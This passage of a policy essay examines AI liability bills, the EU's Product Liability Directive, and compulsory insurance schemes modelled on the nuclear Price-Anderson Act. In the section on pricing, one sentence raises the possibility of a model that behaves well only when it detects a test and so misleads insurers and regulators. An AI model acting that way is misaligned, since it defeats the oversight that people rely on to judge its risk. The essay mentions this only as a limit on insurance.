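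The leaders' warnings are better evidence in an ordinary negligence case, where they help to prove that a disaster was foreseeable. But if every public warning is used in court, company lawyers will advise executives to stop warning the public.

### Bills to widen liability and bills to limit it

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers under principles taken from product liability. It would also settle whether an AI system is a product. California has already made two smaller changes. One law stops defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. Another lets users sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights for children.

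Other proposals would protect developers that meet set conditions. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, should certify developers that volunteer. Certification would protect a developer from tort claims over its customers' misuse. Senator Cynthia Lummis's narrower RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from certain suits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish technical information about their models. Congress has passed neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act, and both lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

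A safe harbour gives companies a reason to volunteer for inspection and makes the legal standard clear. But a protected developer gains nothing in court from doing more than the certificate requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that this would freeze safety practices while the field is still working out what they should be. Ball's plan would remove liability for misuse, the source of the largest foreseeable harms, so the certifiers would have to be good enough to replace the courts. A safer version would treat certification as evidence of reasonable care that a claimant could rebut.

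### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Europe has settled by statute several questions that American courts are still debating. The EU's Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly includes software, so the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer and is liable for defects without proof of fault. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

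The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer does not disclose it, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions.

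If an AI medical assistant gave a patient a dangerous dose, the patient's lawyers in most American states would need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong. In the EU, they could point to the obvious malfunction, and the developer would then have to show that its product was not defective. A third party's contribution to the injury would not reduce the developer's liability to the patient.

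The presumption about broken safety rules will be of limited use at first, because the Digital Omnibus has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers also keep the defence that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence could decide cases about frontier models, whose dangers may surprise the whole field.

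The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI, and neither could a power company whose equipment an AI agent had damaged.

The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission published in 2022, would have helped some of these claimants. It covered cases that depend on fault under national law, and would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, in certain cases, that a developer's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Critics had also argued that the proposal overlapped with the new product rules, but the overlap was only partial. A company hacked by an AI agent, or a job applicant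 unfairly rejected by an algorithm, still has to prove fault and causation under the law of whichever member state hears the case.

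## Insurance and compensation funds for AI catastrophes

Winning a lawsuit does little for victims if the developer cannot pay. Legislatures have dealt with this problem in other fields by making people buy insurance. Massachusetts began requiring it of drivers in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Compulsory insurance also changes what a company does before an accident, because the insurer must assess the company's risk in advance.

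### How an insurer controls a developer

An insurer can charge a careless company more, inspect it, and make safety measures a condition of cover. Cyber insurers have settled on requiring certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication, and now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, as Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes. (Trout works for a start-up that insures AI risks.)

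The insurer can also refuse cover. If the law forbids a company to operate uninsured, a refusal has the same effect as losing a licence. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut tankers carrying Iranian crude off from liability insurance. Nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured ships, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

The developer with $15 billion in assets in the earlier example declined the $200 million precaution because it would have saved only $150 million in expected damages. Now suppose the law caps its liability for the $100 billion catastrophe at $50 billion and requires it to insure that full $50 billion. The precaution cuts the chance of the catastrophe from 2% to 1%, which cuts the insurer's expected claims from $1 billion to $500 million. If the premium falls by the same amount, the developer saves more than the precaution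 costs, so it buys the precaution.

Insurance premiums reward a developer for taking a precaution only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken it. Otherwise the insurer charges the same premium either way, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

### Trout's proposal

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes applying this method to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the weapon involved or the target, such as critical infrastructure. Frontier model developers would have to carry insurance for these events, and their liability would have three features.

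It would be strict, though the developer could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer, and not against the companies that used the model. Without this rule, one event could lead to claims against the developer and thousands of its customers, many of which might have the same insurer. But a power company that carelessly gave an AI agent control of its grid would owe nothing to the victims of a resulting accident. Trout cites research finding that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, but the power company could easily have prevented this accident. A legislature could let the developer's insurer recover some of its payment from a customer that had ignored the developer's instructions.

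Finally, the liability would have a cap. Trout expects premiums to be prohibitive without one, because insurers charge extra for uncertainty. He also doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less.

Compulsory cover would also restrain overconfident developers, because a premium is due every year, whatever the developer believes about the risk.

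### What the proposal borrows from nuclear power

The model for this scheme is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what American reactor owners pay after an accident and guarantees that the money is available up to that limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) give the current figures.

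| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary policy | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | About $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total |
| Surcharge on the pool | The same owners | 5% more, or about $0.75 billion in total |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

The owner of a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for the primary policy. Owners pay nothing into the pool until damages from an accident at any site exceed that site's primary policy. They then pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full pool would take more than six years.

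The pool gives every owner a financial interest in how its competitors run their reactors. The industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Trout hopes that AI developers would police one another in a similar way.

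No accident has used the industry pool. The largest set of claims, from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost about $71 million. The scheme can therefore pay small claims quickly, but nobody knows how well it would work in a catastrophe. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the scheme's limit for a similar American accident, with three reactors failing at one site, would be $47.8 billion, about half the damage from Fukushima.

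### Who would pay for an AI catastrophe

Suppose Congress sets up a similar scheme for ten frontier developers. Each must buy a $2 billion primary policy. If an accident costs more than that, all ten contribute equally, up to $4.8 billion each. Liability is therefore capped at $50 billion.

| Loss | Primary insurer pays | The ten developers pay | Victims or taxpayers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
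| $20 billion | $2 billion | $18 billion ($1.8 billion each) | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $2 billion | $48 billion ($4.8 billion each) | $950 billion |

The scheme deals well with the first two losses. Victims of the $20 billion accident would receive full compensation even if the developer responsible had gone bankrupt, as long as the legislature required the other nine developers to pay the bankrupt one's share. Under the nuclear scheme's actual limits, $3.7 billion of that loss would have been left to Congress. The scheme would barely help after the $1 trillion catastrophe, because 95% of the loss lies above the cap.

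Sharing the cost also weakens each developer's reason to be careful. In the earlier example of a $100 billion catastrophe, the developer responsible would pay $4.8 billion into the pool. Cutting the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point would save it $48 million in expected contributions and perhaps $20 million in premiums, so it would not spend $200 million on a precaution that did this. But the other nine developers would save $432 million between them, so together the ten have good reason to insist on the precaution. The pool therefore needs the power to inspect its members and impose safety rules, or it would make developers less careful than if each paid for its own accidents.

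Collecting the contributions could also be difficult. Reactor owners sell electricity, which people keep buying after an accident at another plant. AI developers depend more on investors, who might abandon the whole industry after a catastrophe, when each company would owe the pool billions. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring developers to set money aside in advance, but this would tie up money that start-ups need.

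### A cap as a reward for certification

Kierans and colleagues also draw on Price-Anderson, adopting its liability cap without its compulsory insurance. They propose that a federal body certify developers that document their safety work thoroughly, and that certification cap a developer's liability. That body would do the checking that Trout assigns to insurers.

A voluntary scheme that offers developers a liability cap would be easier to pass than a mandate, since developers could ignore it. But those most likely to ignore it are the ones that could not pay for a catastrophe. A company with $500 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so a $10 billion cap is worth nothing to it, whereas a company worth hundreds of billions would gain a great deal. The reward is therefore largest for the companies that ordinary liability already deters best. Compulsory insurance also reaches companies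 with few assets, because they cannot operate without it.

### Insurers are leaving the market

Most American companies' existing policies do not mention AI, and insurers generally accept that those policies cover it. But in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the insurance industry, introduced forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the forms' definition of generative AI, which includes any model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". The main form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

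CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that applied to state regulators in 2026 to exclude AI from some policies. It also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, so the next round of renewals will show how many companies lose cover.

American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but victims can claim under the Price-Anderson Act instead. No such scheme exists for AI. If a hospital's AI system harms patients and the hospital's policy excludes AI, the patients can collect only from the hospital's own funds or the developer's.

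Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their use of AI. But CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, so a developer would need 40 of the largest policies to reach the $2 billion primary layer in the example.

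The leading developers have more cover than that, though not nearly enough for a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to Insurance Journal (2025). One person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, and everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. Even $300 million is only 15% of the primary layer in the example.

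OpenAI has also discussed insuring itself through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company, according to a PYMNTS report based on the same story. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it does not bring in an outside inspector and cannot realistically refuse to cover its parent.

Anthropic warned investors of similar limits when it filed to go public in October 2026. It said that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026) and that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning alone proves little.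 But Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026), and a catastrophe could cost many times more.

A law that immediately required $2 billion of cover might therefore halt frontier development, even if Congress did not intend it to. Congress could start with a lower figure and raise it as insurers gained experience, but judging by nuclear insurance, private cover may not grow much. Insurers had $140 million available for Three Mile Island in 1979, roughly $600 million in today's prices, and now offer $500 million per site. Nearly all the growth in nuclear compensation has come from the reactor owners' pool, and an AI scheme would probably have to rely on developers in the same way.

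### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers usually set premiums from past losses, but there are none for AI catastrophes. EconoFact gives the lack of reliable data as one reason insurers doubt they can cover large AI claims. CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests the industry uses to decide whether a risk is insurable. Nobody knows how often losses will occur or how large they could be, and insurers know much less than their customers about which models those customers run and how they run them.

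Trout replies that every new risk starts without a loss record, and that nuclear insurers still priced theirs well. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of running a reactor, which proved roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Insurers can also test an AI model cheaply by attacking it, but they could not cause a meltdown to test a reactor.

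The nuclear comparison is encouraging, but a developer may replace its best model within weeks, whereas a reactor stays much the same for decades. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could also mislead an insurer as easily as a regulator. Trout accepts that rapid change is a difficulty, but points out that cyber insurance is profitable even though insurers price it partly by crude measures such as a company's size and industry. Premiums of that kind would discourage a developer from deploying models too widely, but would not reward it for taking the $200 million precaution.

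Better information would help insurers more than better formulas would. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system, and government-licensed verifiers like those in the FRONTIER Act. Insurers could use the verifiers' findings to check whether a developer's safeguards exist. They cannot set premiums using the confidential reports that California collects under SB 53.

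### One failure, thousands of claims

Insurance normally works because only a few customers have a claim in any year. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% annual chance of a $10 million loss. It expects about ten claims a year, costing $100 million in total. If all 1,000 customers rely on the same AI model and one flaw would harm them all, the insurer faces a 1% annual chance of 1,000 claims at once. Its average annual cost is still $100 million, but it now needs $10 billion in reserve.

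Insurers tend to withdraw after a catastrophic loss. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly limited or stopped selling terrorism cover. Banks often refuse to lend without that cover, so major construction projects stalled until the government supported the insurance market.

Exclusive liability would help here, because the developer's policy and the pool would cover all the claims from one flaw, up to a known limit. Trout concedes that spreading the cost works poorly for catastrophes. He values insurers mainly because a large possible loss gives them a strong reason to study the risk and insist on safeguards.

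CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal layer of insurance for losses that private insurers cannot absorb. Taxpayers would probably pay much of the cost of a catastrophe anyway, so it matters more whether developers pay for the guarantee beforehand. If they pay nothing, the public subsidises the riskiest models. A fee that rose with the risk would keep some pressure on developers to reduce it, but officials would then have to estimate that risk, which insurers find very hard.

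### What a cap leaves out

Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability limit an unjustified subsidy because it spares reactor owners the full cost of the worst accidents. The same objection applies to a liability cap for AI developers. A precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to society, but under a $200 billion cap it saves the developer and its insurers only $2 billion, so they would lose money by spending $3 billion on it.

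Trout answers that a company's assets limit what it can pay, with or without a cap. If the cap is set well above those assets and the company is insured up to the cap, more money is available than the company could have paid alone. This argument was strong in 2024 but no longer applies to the largest developers. Anthropic's market value is now several times $200 billion, so a $200 billion cap could protect the company from damages it might otherwise have to pay. The argument still holds for start-ups, and it would hold for Anthropic if a catastrophe wiped out most of its value. Congress could set each developer's cap in proportion to its size. Even then, only a direct legal duty would make a developer take precautions against harm above the cap.

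### Whether insurers reduce risk

The best-supported objection is that insurers often do little to make their customers safer. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, a 2022 article by the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, gives several reasons, which Trout summarises. Inspections are expensive. An insurer that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its competitors, and one that makes strict demands may lose customers to a more lenient rival. An insurer's advice can also expose it to lawsuits.

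CSIS says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. After a breach, some insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced what the insurer might have to pay but left the company less able to prevent another breach.

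Trout replies that most of these obstacles come from competition, and that catastrophe cover would have little of it. Insurers would have to pool their resources to offer such cover, as they do in American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells nuclear liability policies. A customer that dislikes the pool's demands cannot go elsewhere, and no rival can profit from the pool's research. Strict liability would also remove the reason to hide evidence of negligence. Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the developers would own together. If they did not set one up, the government could require them to buy cover from a joint pool run by insurance companies.

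The reply is persuasive about incentives, but a single insurer that can refuse compulsory cover has a licensing authority's power without its public duties. It would consider the claims it might have to pay, but not the harm above the cap or the good a model might do. In a mutual, a few large developers would also judge their smaller competitors. American antitrust law forbids insurers to organise boycotts, which gives a rejected start-up some protection, but a developer should also be able to appeal to a public body.

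Trout's historical evidence is harder to assess. Injury rates among American workers halved between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers liable for accidents and insurers had sent in safety engineers. Serious incidents at nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%. Insurers probably contributed to both improvements, but factories also acquired better machinery, and nuclear plants had a federal regulator throughout. Trout himself says that insurance cannot fully replace regulation, and it has never done so in the nuclear industry, his main example, where every commercial reactor also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
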